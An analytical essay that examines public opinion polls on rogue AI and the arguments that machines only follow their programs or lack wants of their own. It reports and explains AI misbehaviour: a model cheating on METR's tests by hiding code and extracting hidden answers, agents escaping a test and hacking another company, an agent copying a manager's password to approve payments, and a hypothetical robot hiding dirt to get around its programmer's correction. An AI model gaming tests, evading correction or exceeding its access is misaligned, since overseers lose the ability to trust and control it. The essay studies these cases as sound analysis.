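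American concern about AI causing human extinction fell between April 2023 and the end of 2024, even as AI systems became much more capable. In April 2023, YouGov asked 20,810 adults how concerned they were about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth", and 46% were very or somewhat concerned. When YouGov (2023) repeated the question to 1,989 adults that November, the figure was 43%. By the end of 2024 it was 36% of 1,110 adults, according to MarketingProfs, a trade publisher.

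In July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, escaped a test and hacked into another company's systems. To find out whether this made people more afraid of rogue AI, as one would expect, researchers need questions that pollsters asked in the same words before and after the incident. Few such questions exist. Our World in Data, which publishes long-run statistics, says that comparable opinion data on AI over long periods is rare.

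Quinnipiac's polls give the cleanest comparison over time. *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm them* (Birnbaum, 2026) reports that 55% of the 1,397 adults Quinnipiac telephoned in mid-March expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, 11 points more than in April 2025. By the end of September the figure was 53%. That change is smaller than the March poll's margin of error, so opinion on this question had barely moved since March, and the large rise came before July.

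Reuters and Ipsos began asking in March whether AI was having a negative impact on society. The share who thought so rose from 36% in August to 39% in September, the highest yet. But each poll included only about 1,300 people, so a three-point change could easily be chance, and the August poll was also taken after the incidents.

Bigger changes appear over longer periods. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026) covers 5,154 adults surveyed between 5 July and 1 August. The share who were angry about AI had risen by 11 points since late 2024. Half said they were worried, as did 48% of daily AI users. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, concern that AI could end humanity rose sharply among liberals between 2023 and September 2026 but hardly changed among conservatives.

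| Question | Earlier answer | Later answer | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will do more harm than good in daily life (Quinnipiac) | 55%, March 2026 | 53%, September 2026 | −2 points |
| AI is having a negative impact on society (Reuters/Ipsos) | 36%, August 2026 | 39%, September 2026 | +3 points |
| Angry about AI (Rutgers) | 19%, late 2024 | 30%, July 2026 | +11 points |
| Concerned that AI will end humanity, liberals (YouGov) | 42%, 2023 | 61%, September 2026 | +19 points |
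| Concerned that AI will end humanity, conservatives (YouGov) | 45%, 2023 | 44%, September 2026 | −1 point |

The last three rows don't show how much of the change happened after July, because Rutgers was still interviewing people when the incidents occurred and YouGov's comparison covers three years. The liberals may have begun to worry in 2025.

In response to a different YouGov question in March 2026, 41% of Americans said they were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race. AI is a technology, so if people answered consistently, no more than 41% were concerned about AI in particular. By September, concern about AI was above that level among both liberals and conservatives, which hints at a rise in between. But people do not always answer consistently, and the word "AI" may frighten some who would not worry about "a technology".

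Answers to questions about the speed of AI development look steady, although pollsters worded the questions differently. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) shows that in February 2026, 63% thought AI was advancing too quickly and 16% were not sure. Without the "not sure" respondents, the figure would have been 75%. YouGov (2026) found 71% in May, in a poll where the three possible answers added up to 100%. The AP-NORC poll in October found 64%, with almost everyone choosing an answer. So the format of the question affected these figures more than anything that happened between February and October.

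Answers to another Pew question, about people's general mood, had barely changed before July. Pew Research Center (2026) asked 3,488 adults between 22 and 28 June how the increased use of AI in daily life made them feel. It found that 52% felt more concerned than excited, compared with 50% a year earlier, and 37% felt both equally. If a future survey repeats the question, the June results would provide a good baseline for opinion just before the incidents.

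Events in September further complicate the comparison, because anyone who became alarmed that month may have been reacting to AI executives rather than to the agents. Early in the month, a researcher at Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, resigned, warning that AI could wipe out humanity. On 12 September the company's chief executive called for a slowdown, and Public First began its interviews the next day. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% of respondents said they had followed the news that AI companies wanted to slow down.

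None of the questions in the table is about whether AI will act on its own. Quinnipiac's is about day-to-day life, which a hacked company may not affect. Someone could have become convinced in July that AI agents sometimes disobey their makers and still think AI does them more good than harm because it helps with their tax return. The steady answer to Quinnipiac's question is therefore poor evidence that people's beliefs about rogue AI stayed the same.

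### Worry outside the United States

Public First asked its question for *Politico* in the United States, Canada, Britain, France, Germany and Spain, with more than 2,000 people in each. According to the Ukrainian news site Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026), 55% to 65% of respondents in each country saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. The American figure was 63%. In each country, 22% to 33% saw a very low risk or none.

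In the United States, 17% of people thought that AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. The average across all six countries was 12%, which implies an average of about 11% in the other five. Support for a pause in developing more powerful systems varied little, from 45% to 51%.

As in America, the same fear looks small when people have to rank it against other threats. When YouGov let people in several Western countries choose three possible causes of human extinction from a list, only 9% to 16% included robots or AI, while 53% to 65% chose nuclear war. Concern may have grown since. In September 2026, after a week of warnings about AI, YouGov headed its British results *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*.

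All these countries are wealthy and Western. Their answers are little guide to opinion in India, Nigeria or China.

### Fearing a machine that only follows orders

Someone can believe that AI only follows orders and still fear misuse, perhaps because an obedient machine would never refuse a harmful order. That person could truthfully tell Quinnipiac that they were very concerned about human survival, and would pick misuse in the forced-choice question.

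He may also expect future AI, which Quinnipiac asked about, to act on its own even if he thinks today's systems cannot. Or he may be fairly sure that no AI will ever act on its own, but worry about the small chance that he is wrong. His beliefs contradict each other only if he is certain that no AI system could ever act without orders and also worries that one will.

One survey shows that many people do combine the two. *U.S. public attitudes on artificial intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 2,519 American adults from 7 to 16 October 2025. It asked almost the direct question that Rethink Priorities had wanted, which was whether generative AI systems, such as ChatGPT, "can only do what humans tell them to do". 41.5% agreed at least somewhat, 33.3% disagreed and 25.2% did neither. Half of those who agreed did so only "somewhat".

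The 41.5% figure may be a little high, because the researchers had just described generative AI to respondents as "a tool". Some respondents may also have agreed only because a chatbot writes nothing until someone prompts it.

Of the same people, 85.6% thought AI was at least somewhat risky for society. Since 41.5% thought generative AI can only do what humans tell it to do, at least 27.1% of the sample, or about two-thirds of that group, must have held both views. Using AI in science and technology would have unintended harmful consequences according to 69.5%, so at least 11% of the sample believed this and also thought generative AI can only do what it is told. They may have been thinking of badly worded instructions, which an AI that only follows instructions would still carry out.

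We can learn little about stronger fears from the published totals. Of the whole sample, 48.6% rated AI's risk to society in the top two categories. Anywhere from none to all of the 41.5% could be in this group. Eom and colleagues could narrow that range with the data they already have, by counting how many respondents gave both answers.

Even that count would not separate fear of misuse from fear of rogue AI. A better survey would ask whether present AI systems could defy their developers unprompted, and then whether future ones could. It would also ask how worried people were about misuse and how likely they thought it was, and then ask the same about AI acting on its own. If most of the worried people who said AI could not defy its developers feared only misuse, their opinions would be consistent. If many of them also feared AI acting on its own, their belief that it could not defy its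 developers is probably weak, and an alarming news story might change it.

To find out, researchers would need to question the same people before and after such a story. The 2026 polls had different respondents each time, so they cannot show whether anyone who thought in June that machines only follow orders had changed their mind by September.

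## The argument that a machine can only follow its program

The programming argument has three premises:

1. Everything a machine does follows from its program.
2. People write the program.
3. Whatever follows from a program stays within what its writers intended or could have foreseen.

If all three claims are true, a machine cannot act against its makers, since they either wanted whatever it does or could have seen it coming and changed the program. The claim that everything follows from the program is true but not reassuring. The claim that people write the program is only partly true of machines that run on a trained model, as today's chatbots do. The claim about intention and foresight is false even for programs that people write by hand.

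### Lovelace's note and Samuel's reply

The best-known statement of the argument dates from 1843, when the English mathematician Ada Lovelace described the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage planned but never completed. To prevent "exaggerated ideas" about its powers, she wrote that it "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and can do "whatever we know how to order it to perform".

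The quotation alone makes Lovelace sound more dismissive than she was. She knew that someone could specify every step of a calculation without knowing the result. Earlier in the same notes, she pointed out that the engine could work out a formula nobody had worked out before, provided someone knew which operations to carry out. She hoped it would settle calculations that people kept getting wrong. For example, astronomers had published about 295 numbers describing disturbances in the moon's motion, but their results agreed precisely on only 101.

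Lovelace was also writing about one particular machine, the Analytical Engine. Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, agreed with the physicist Douglas Hartree that her remark did not rule out a machine that could learn, and that the evidence available to her gave no reason to expect one. Turing added that the Analytical Engine might have had this ability without Lovelace or Babbage realising, because with enough storage and speed it could have imitated any other digital computer, including one that learns.

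Arthur Samuel, a researcher at IBM, made the argument more carefully in a September 1960 reply in *Science* to an article by the mathematician Norbert Wiener. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reproduces the central passage. Samuel wrote that a machine is not a genie and has no will, and that, apart from the occasional malfunction, only what has been put into it comes out. If it seems to have intentions, they are the programmer's, or they are "subsidiary intentions derived from these" by rules that the programmer specified. He thought anyone who disagreed had to believe either that magic exists or that human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines.

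The idea of subsidiary intentions makes Samuel's version harder to refute than Lovelace's. If an opponent pointed to a machine doing something its programmer never thought of, Samuel could reply that the machine had derived this from an aim the programmer gave it.

### A program that beat its author

Samuel had more reason than most people to think that a machine could outgrow its program, because he had written a checkers (draughts) program that beat him. He reported in 1959 that a computer could learn to play the game better than the person who wrote its program, after only 8 or 10 hours of play. He gave it the rules, "a sense of direction" and an incomplete list of features of the game that might matter, but did not tell it how much each one mattered.

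Wiener's *God and Golem, Inc.*, finished in 1963, explains how a program of this kind works. The program scores each legal move by multiplying features such as command of the board, mobility and number of pieces by weights and adding the results, then makes the move with the highest score. After a number of games, it adjusts the weights based on its wins and losses.

In Wiener's example, the weights for command, mobility and pieces might be 10, 3 and 2, or 9, 4 and 4. Suppose one move gains only 2 units of command, while another gains 1 unit of command, 1 of mobility and 2 pieces. Under the first set of weights, the moves score 20 and 17, so the program chooses the first move. Under the other set, they score 18 and 21, so it chooses the second. Samuel wrote the procedure for adjusting the weights, but the values it produced depended on the games.

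In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the article that provoked Samuel, Wiener (1960) attacked what he considered the view of "the man in the street", that nothing can come out of a machine which nobody has put into it. As evidence, he reported that checkers programs could clearly outplay their programmers after 10 to 20 hours, and he concluded that they escaped their makers' "completely effective control". In his later book, Wiener conceded that the designer had built in the machine's intelligence "in one sense", but argued that if Samuel had foreseen all of its habits, he should have had no difficulty beating it.

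Accounts differ on how good Samuel's program was. Wiener acknowledged that Samuel was no expert and could beat the machine again after a little more instruction and practice. Burck (1964), in the *Fortune* article *Will the computer outwit man?*, reported that it now beat Samuel consistently. According to the University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy*, the program was never as good as claimed. Wiener's point holds in each case, because it depends only on the program having beaten the man who wrote it for a time, which nobody disputed.

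Still, "escape" is too strong a word. Samuel could have stopped or rewritten the program whenever he liked, and it could only make legal checkers moves. It surprised him by playing well, which was exactly what he wanted, so it had not turned against him.

### Everything follows from the program

The claim that a machine's program determines everything it does needs only small corrections. The machine's behaviour also depends on what people type into it or what its sensors detect. A programmer can include a random element, which Turing compared to throwing a die, and, as Samuel said, parts occasionally fail. Otherwise, as Turing explained, someone who knew a digital computer's starting state and all its inputs could in principle predict everything it would do.

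Even if everything a machine does follows from its program, that doesn't limit how much harm it can do, because the program itself can lead to a disaster. Similarly, a river can flood a town while following the laws of physics. People who are reassured that a machine "only follows its program" are presumably imagining a harmless program. Whether it is harmless depends on who wrote it and how well they understood what it would do.

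Paul Armer of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, also answered the sceptics in 1960. His paper *Attitudes toward Intelligent Machines* treated intelligence as a continuum that includes both people and machines. If he was right, the fact that machines have programs doesn't settle how far along that continuum they will get, and people can find out only by building them.

### Who writes a trained model?

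People write the procedure that adjusts a trained model's numbers, not the numbers themselves, as in the example of the learned spam filter. In 1950, Turing proposed a similar approach, which was to write a simple "child" program and then teach it, partly with rewards and punishments. He wanted a quicker way to produce a program that could pass for a person in conversation, because he estimated that writing one directly might take about sixty programmers fifty years.

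Turing expected the teacher of a learning machine to be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside". He contrasted this with ordinary computing, in which the programmer tries to keep a clear picture of the machine's state at every moment. He wrote that the view that a machine can do only what we know how to order it to do "appears strange" when the machine learns.

Some of Turing's readers might object that a machine's rules must stay the same, or they would not be its rules. He replied that the basic rules do stay the same, and that learning changes only less fundamental ones. He compared this with the US Constitution, presumably because it stays in force while Congress passes and repeals ordinary laws.

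Turing's distinction shows that the argument changes the meaning of "program" halfway through, and neither meaning makes both premises true of a trained model. If the word means only the code that people wrote, then people do write the program, but the machine's behaviour does not follow from it alone. The spam filter, for example, came to treat the school's invoice differently although its code never changed. If the word means everything inside the machine that determines its behaviour, including the learned weights, then the behaviour does follow from the program, but nobody wrote a large part of it.

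A defender might answer that people also choose the training examples, so they write the program indirectly. But people can choose examples without knowing what a machine will learn from them. The programmer of the spam filter could have read every message in her collection and still not known what weight "invoice" would get. A chatbot's developers could not even read all of its training examples in a lifetime.

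Developers also can't easily work out what a model has learned by watching what it does. Turing put a small program on the computer at Manchester that took any sixteen-figure number and returned another number. He defied anyone to learn enough from its replies to predict the reply to a number they had not tried. Developers of trained models have some advantages over Turing's challengers, since they can look inside the model and it usually responds to similar questions in similar ways. But no set of tests covers everything that users will ask.

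The premise that people write the program remains true of the ordinary software around a model.

### Unforeseen results

People who write every line of a program may still not know what it will do. For example, one program takes a whole number and halves it if it is even, or triples it and adds one if it is odd, and repeats this until it reaches 1. Starting from 26, it finishes in 10 steps and never goes above 40. Starting from 27, it takes 111 steps and climbs as high as 9,232. The programmer would have intended every step, but would probably still have to run the program to discover this difference.

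Turing wrote that machines took him by surprise "with great frequency", usually because he had calculated in a hurry what they would do. He thought the view that machines cannot surprise us came from the mistaken assumption that anyone who knows a fact immediately knows all of its consequences. He expected critics to say that such surprises came from a creative act in his own mind and were no credit to the machine. That objection might be fair if the question is whether machines are creative, but regardless of who deserves the credit, a programmer can't take steps to prevent behavior she hasn't foreseen.

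A more careful defender would say that the programmer could have foreseen the machine's behavior, given enough time. Wiener accepted that people may in principle be able to understand any machine they build, but he objected that they may understand it too late, because machines work so much faster than people do. A driver who needs two seconds to notice a wall and brake will hit it if it is one second away. People also need enough information to know when to intervene. Wiener compared people who lack this information to patients with ataxia, who may have sound muscles but cannot stand up because they no longer sense their body's position.

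Most unforeseen results are harmless, so to show that a machine can act against its makers' wishes, Wiener needed cases in which the result was also unwelcome. He offered two. In the first, someone programs a bottle factory for maximum productivity, and it makes so many unsaleable bottles that the owner may go bankrupt before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

Wiener's other case is a machine that learns when to launch a nuclear attack. It would have to learn from war games, because fighting enough real wars to train it would probably wipe out humanity. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine may choose a policy that wins "a nominal victory on points" and destroys the country.

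Wiener compared such machines to the magic in folk tales. In W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for the death of his son. Wiener thought machines carry out instructions literally, as genies do in stories, and that people should therefore make very sure that the purpose they put into a machine is the one they really want. Samuel's answer, that a machine is not a genie and does not work by magic, misses the point of the comparison, because Wiener did not think machines were magical.

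### A robot that earns points for dirt

Both of Wiener's cases are large and imaginary, but a household robot can go wrong in the same way. Suppose a programmer writes software that gives a cleaning robot 1 point for each unit of dirt it collects. The software lists the plans the robot could complete in a day, adds up the points for each and carries out the plan with the highest total.

The room contains 10 units of dirt. If the robot cleans the room and stops, it earns 10 points. If it keeps tipping the dirt back onto the carpet until it has collected the same dirt five times, it earns 50, so it does that. The robot has followed its program without malfunctioning, but it keeps dirtying its owner's carpet. Samuel would be right to say that everything in the machine was put there by the programmer.

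Once the programmer hears about the problem, the cause is obvious to her. She changes the software so the robot loses 2 points for each unit of dirt it tips out. The robot detects this with a ceiling camera, which cannot see behind the sofa.

| Plan | Original points | Points after the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Clean the room once and stop | 10 | 10 |
| Collect the dirt five times, tipping it out in the middle of the room | 50 | −30 |
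| Collect the dirt five times, tipping it out behind the sofa | 50 | 50 |

To collect the dirt five times, the robot has to tip it out four times, and it loses 80 points if the camera sees this. The software therefore chooses to tip the dirt out behind the sofa.

The original problem looked like a badly worded order. The new behaviour is closer to going rogue, because the robot now works around the correction. Someone who watched it carry dirt behind the sofa would probably say it was hiding something. But no line in the software tells it to hide anything, and it needs no feelings about its owner to do so. Both behaviours came from the same instruction, to choose the plan with the most points.

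The programmer could do better by rewarding a clean floor at the end of the day instead of the amount of dirt collected, so that the robot would gain nothing by tipping dirt out. But the robot must still measure how clean the floor is, and if it uses its own dirt sensor, it might earn the full reward with a sock over the sensor. The programmer may well get the rules right eventually, because a small robot can do only so many things in a living room. Writing such rules would be much harder for an AI agent with a web browser and a bank login, which has far more plans to choose from.

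### A model that cheats on its tests

A commercial AI model did something similar in 2026. In June, METR (2026), an organisation that tests what AI models can do, published a summary of its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, a new model from OpenAI. METR had given it a series of software tasks to estimate its "time horizon", which is the length of task that a model completes half the time. (METR measures length by how long the task would take a person.)

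The result depended heavily on how METR treated cheating. METR defines cheating as improving a score by exploiting bugs in the test or using a strategy that the task does not allow. It detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. On one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that would reveal information about tests it was not supposed to see. On another, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer.

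Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*, reports the estimates that METR got when it treated cheating in different ways:

| How METR treated attempts that involved cheating | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| As failures, which is its usual rule | about 11.3 hours |
| Left them out | 71 hours (plausible range 13 to 11,400) |
| As successes | more than 270 hours |

The highest figure is almost seven weeks of full-time work, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, while the lowest is little more than a long day. METR considered none of them a robust measurement.

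The way testers score cheating can greatly change a model's time horizon, which depends on where its success rate crosses 50%. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves three honestly, cheats on five and fails two. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 80% if cheating counts as success, and 60% (three out of five) if the tester throws out the five suspect attempts. METR also had few tasks at the top of the range. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*, only five of the 228 tasks in its collection are designed to take 16 hours or more.

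METR wanted to know how well the model could write software, and the robot's owner wanted a clean floor. In both cases the machine found a way to score well without providing what the people wanted. Some of the cheating may resemble the badly worded order, because a test with a bug in it rewards the wrong thing. But METR's definition also covers strategies that a task forbids, and a model that uses one disobeys its instructions as well as missing their purpose.

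This is evidence about one model, and METR warns that its prompts can affect how often a model cheats. According to Buntz, OpenAI also acknowledged in its own documentation that it had seen "instances of the model cheating on tasks and fabricating research results". In August, the software developer jumploops (2026) wrote in *Sol loves to cheat* that a system he had built around the model reached 94% on a different set of tasks before he discovered that it had started to cheat. His account is an anecdote, but he had no obvious reason to discredit his own score.

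Stealing the answers to a coding test is also very different from resisting one's makers, and incidents on real systems need to be considered separately. The cheating is relevant here because, according to the programming argument, a machine can only behave in ways its makers intended or could have foreseen.

METR was looking for cheating, so somebody had foreseen it. Foreseeing a problem is often enough to fix it in a hand-written program, because the programmer can find the line that causes it and delete that line. A trained model has no line that tells it to cheat, so its developers can only change what they reward and train it further. They then have to test it again to find out whether it has stopped cheating or has learned to cheat in ways they don't detect.

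### What is left of the argument

Someone who accepts all this can still defend a weaker version of the argument. People may not write or foresee everything a trained model does, but its behaviour still results from their choices of data, rewards and design, and from their decision to use it. People therefore remain responsible for what it does.

Samuel held something close to this view. When he called AI "neither a myth nor a threat to man" in *Artificial Intelligence* (Samuel, 1962), a machine had already outplayed him. In 1964 he told *Fortune* that machines would one day modify their own rules, program other machines and even design more powerful ones. But he insisted that they would do none of this until people had shown them how, and so people would stay in charge.

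Much of this argument is right. Choices people made can explain why GPT-5.6 Sol cheats. For example, if its training rewarded answers that passed a test, it may sometimes have rewarded answers that passed dishonestly. People can investigate these choices and choose differently next time. A machine is also limited by what it is connected to. Samuel's program could only play checkers, so it could not do serious harm.

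But people can be the source of a machine's behaviour without controlling it. In the same *Fortune* article, the computer scientists Allen Newell and Herbert Simon argue that people are no more or less determinate than computers. Genes program people at birth, and their later behaviour depends on how they absorb experience. If so, a teenager's behaviour comes from his parents' genes and the home they gave him, yet he can still go out after they have told him to stay in.

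Samuel would have rejected the comparison, since he thought that people have a will and machines do not. But whatever the truth about human will, a machine can be entirely mechanical and still do things that its makers did not want and failed to prevent, as the robot behind the sofa did. Samuel left out this simpler possibility when he offered a choice between believing in magic and believing that human will is an illusion.

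Samuel's idea of subsidiary intentions even helps to explain how this happens. In the case of the agent that found its manager's password and approved the company's payments itself, the company wanted it to pay the bills, paying them required approval, and the password was a way to get approval. Each aim derives from the one before, as Samuel said, and the original aim came from people. But the same people also wanted a manager to check every payment, and the agent's derived aim conflicted with that.

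Samuel was confident partly because he believed that people could not build an intelligent machine without first understanding intelligence. According to Burck, he allowed for one apparent exception, a machine as complex as the brain that would act independently of people. But because nobody knew enough about how the brain's cells connect, he guessed that anyone building a reasonable copy of the brain was about as likely as every American having a heart attack on the same night.

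Researchers had already begun to build simple machines, such as the Perceptron, that learned to recognise letters and numbers by automatically strengthening their connections when they succeeded. Today's trained models also learn by adjusting connections, but on a far larger scale. They are not copies of the brain, so Samuel may have been right about the odds against building one. But their developers made them capable of writing software and holding a conversation without first working out in detail how to do either. People can evidently build such a machine before they understand it, so Samuel's reason for expecting control to keep pace with ability no longer holds.

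Samuel did not change his mind about Wiener. In *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, Samuel (1981) called Wiener's later fears "largely unjustified" and his concern with the dangers of automation almost paranoid. Computers had by then done a great deal of good, but few of them learned anything, so their record could not show what machines would do once training produced most of their behaviour. Samuel also criticised Wiener's 1952 view that computers would always be too simple to be dangerous in their own right. He wrote that Wiener had wrongly assumed that what was difficult for a computer was impossible. Samuel's own estimate about brain-like machines should be read with the same caution.

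The argument is strongest on responsibility. If the cleaning robot ruins a carpet, the company that sold it cannot reasonably blame the robot, whether the programmer wrote the offending rule or the robot learned it. But people can be held responsible for a harm they could not have controlled at the time. A dog's owner may have to pay for a bite she did her best to prevent, partly because dogs sometimes do things their owners have not told them to do.

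## The argument that a machine has no wants of its own

When Samuel wrote that a machine has no will, he gave a reason for calm that would cover even a machine whose behaviour nobody wrote or foresaw. About 5% of the people who rejected the extinction statement in 2023 gave a reason of this sort. Spelled out, the no-wants argument goes like this:

1. A machine will turn against people only if it has a motive.
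2. Only something with desires, emotions or consciousness can have a motive.
3. Machines have no desires, emotions or consciousness.

Therefore machines will not turn against people.

The problem is the word "motive", which could mean two things. If it means a felt desire, such as resentment or ambition, premise 2 is true by definition, but premise 1 is false, because the cleaning robot worked around its programmer's correction without resenting her. If it means whatever makes a system steer towards one outcome rather than another, premise 1 is reasonable, but premise 2 is false, because a chess program steers towards checkmate. Premise 3 may well be true, but the argument fails on either reading.

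### Feeling and steering

Consciousness here means having experiences. Astral Codex Ten's *The New AI Consciousness Paper* quotes a scholarly definition, under which a thing has conscious experiences if there is "something it is like" to be the one having them. Being conscious doesn't require much intelligence. An emotion is a state such as fear or anger, which in people usually combines a feeling, a bodily change and an urge to act. Goal-directedness is defined only by how a system selects its actions, not by whether it has experiences or emotions.

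A thermostat is barely goal-directed. It turns the heating on when the room is cold, and keeps it on even if someone leaves a window open. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk), puts the thermostat at one end of a spectrum. A thermostat that also controls the windows is further along, and a system that upgrades the house, buys research and builds a mining empire to keep the room at 68°F is far beyond that. Each step makes the system better at reaching the temperature, but none obviously gives it a feeling about the temperature.

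A chess program pursues its goal much more flexibly than a thermostat, because if its opponent blocks one route to checkmate, it looks for another. AI agents do the same outside games. An agent told to move customer records to a new database may find a folder locked, try another route and keep a list of the remaining work. People can predict whether it will try to get into the folder without knowing whether it feels frustrated.

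Feeling can also occur without the motive that usually comes with it. People with pain asymbolia report being in pain but are indifferent to it, as Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*.

### The intentional stance

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett coined the term "intentional stance" for treating a system as if it had beliefs and goals, and predicting that it will do what is sensible given them. He contrasted this with predicting from physics or from knowledge of the system's design. For example, a chess player who assumes that a program wants to win, and knows where the pieces are, can predict that it will move its queen out of danger. Nobody could predict the move by tracing the currents in the program's chips, and working through its code by hand would take far too long.

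The same assumption works against a human opponent, who may be nervous. Since it predicts the behavior of both, we can't tell from its success whether the program feels anything.

Whether the program really has beliefs and goals is a separate question. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* sets out an argument, associated with another philosopher, Jerry Fodor, that treating people as having beliefs and desires predicts their behaviour so well that these must really exist, as structures in the brain that hold information. People can also predict ChatGPT by treating it as a helpful, honest assistant with goals, so perhaps it contains something similar. One objection is that the model may only be playing the part of an assistant, as an actor plays a thief. But a model playing a thief could still do real harm if it had access to someone's bank account. And even if Fodor's argument succeeds, it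 shows only that the model stores information that guides its behaviour, not that it feels anything.

*The Embodied Hijack* cites a systematic review which found that users ascribe beliefs, intentions and goals to systems even when they acknowledge that the systems have none.

### Why different tasks lead to the same steps

A machine that feels nothing could still have reasons to stay switched on, keep anyone from changing its goal, and gain access, resources and information, because these help with almost any long task. Specialists call this idea instrumental convergence. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) credits its best-known statements to Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom, and repeats the computer scientist Stuart Russell's example that you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead.

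Suppose the agent moving the customer records rates each plan by its chance of finishing on time. If it works with the access it has, the chance is 60%, because some folders are locked and the office network logs it out every night. If it first copies an administrator's password, the chance is 90%, so it copies the password. The password would probably also help if the job were translating a manual or booking a conference, though the percentages would be different.

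Its developers could discourage this by deducting points for using someone else's password. Whether that works depends on the size of the deduction and how much the task is worth.

| Value of finishing | Deduction for copying the password | Score with existing access | Score with the password | Plan chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 60 | 90 | copy the password |
| 100 | 20 | 60 | 70 | copy the password |
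| 100 | 50 | 60 | 40 | keep to existing access |
| 1,000 | 50 | 600 | 850 | copy the password |

Training may give a real model something that works like such a deduction, but nobody can look up its size.

The agent is not hostile to the administrator. Grace gives a similar example, in which one person wants everything to be red and another wants everything to be cubes. They could agree on red cubes, but they become rivals if both projects might fail for lack of energy. Bengio adds that a system could come to aim at self-preservation in several ways. Someone who would welcome rule by AI might deliberately give it that aim, or the system might seize control of the mechanism that delivers its rewards and then have to protect itself to keep that control. He thinks it is unclear whether even an AI more capable than people would need to be conscious, and he worries about what such a system could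 do and what it would aim at.

### How much this predicts

An agent won't necessarily seek power just because power would be useful to it. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) separates three claims that people often treat as one: that power would help with many goals, that many intelligent agents will therefore pursue it, and that they will pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. He thinks the arguments he examines don't establish the third claim. He writes that money would help him with many of his own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law.

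In the table's terms, Thorstad's deduction for robbing banks is large. He argues that an AI would disempower humanity only if it gave that outcome far too small a deduction, or valued some other goal so highly that it outweighed the deduction, as in the last row. A small difference between its goals and ours wouldn't be enough, since a system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would also be misaligned.

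This is a good objection to the prediction of catastrophe, but it doesn't support the no-wants argument. Thorstad stays out of the bank because he cares about other things, whereas a machine with a task and no other wants would have nothing to hold it back.

Thorstad expects language models to have something that does the same job, because they understand moral reasons and instructions so well. He told GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to suppose it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible. He then asked whether it would consider giving every living person tumours to speed up its research. It refused and gave sensible reasons. But a model can give the right answer about a plan and still behave badly during a task. GPT-5.6 Sol could presumably have explained what is wrong with cheating, yet it used strategies that METR's tasks did not allow.

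His argument about scale is stronger. He argues that no known case of training going wrong comes close to the degree of error a catastrophe would need, and that many of these cases involve very simple systems. In one of his examples, an agent that had learned to open chests with keys began collecting keys and ignoring the chests. The OpenAI agents that hacked into another company in July 2026, the month after his paper, went much further than that, but still came nowhere near disempowering humanity.

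Tarsney is more sympathetic to the claim and tries to make it precise. He models an agent that moves through a tree of choices and chance events, always choosing the branch with the best expected result. To represent ignorance of the agent's final goals, he treats them as drawn at random, without favouring any outcome. He finds that such an agent does tend to pursue power, on several definitions of power, so the claim contains at least "an element of truth".

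But Tarsney also proves that sets of options can't always be ranked by how much power they give. For example, a bank login gives more power to an agent that pays bills, while the key to an archive gives more to one that writes history, so someone who doesn't know the agent's goal can't predict which it will choose. The prediction improves if the agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, which would serve almost any goal. Tarsney's result also assumes a perfectly consistent maximiser, and he is sceptical of the usual argument that advanced AI will be one. Developers also don't choose an AI's goals at random. Their training might remove the tendency to seek power, and Tarsney considers it unclear how hard that will be.

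### Do present systems have goals?

Grace doubts that "goal-directed" has a single meaning. In the strictest sense, a goal-directed system always does whatever scores highest by a single fixed standard, so it would have reason to control anything that affected its score. No real system can do this, because it would take too much computation. Grace calls anything that merely pushes towards a goal, including a person, a "pseudo-agent". A robot made of a huge number of "if this, then that" reflexes might tidy a house reliably without ever looking for strange new ways to do it.

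Customers might even prefer such systems. She observes that employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who help the company succeed in unexpected ways. She imagines an AI that makes plans and forecasts to keep Walmart profitable but never builds technology to manipulate everyone's brains, because its makers didn't design it for that kind of behaviour.

Grace wrote this in August 2022, before ChatGPT, and guessed that the systems of the time were closer to a bundle of reflexes. In one future she described, companies mostly wanted AI that turned an input into an output, as an image generator does, without trying to bring anything about. That hasn't happened. Tarsney notes that a language model isn't particularly goal-directed by itself, but developers can place one inside software that plans and acts on a user's objective, and AI companies now build many such agents. Grace's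 point that goal-directedness comes in degrees still holds, and most of today's agents probably fall far short of the mining empire.

An agent's goals may also be unstable, and its attempts to make them more consistent may fail. Grace describes an entity that prefers apples to bananas, likes bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. If it notices that something is wrong and decides to value oranges and pears equally, its preferences are still circular. This is a reason to doubt that AI agents will drift into single-minded pursuit of anything. It is less reassuring about smaller harms, because the agent that took its manager's password only had to keep its goal until it had paid the bills.

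For the same reason, the word "want" can lead people to expect ambition or a grudge from a machine, though nothing in these examples requires either. When they find neither, they may wrongly conclude that the machine isn't aiming at anything.

### What the public believes about machine minds

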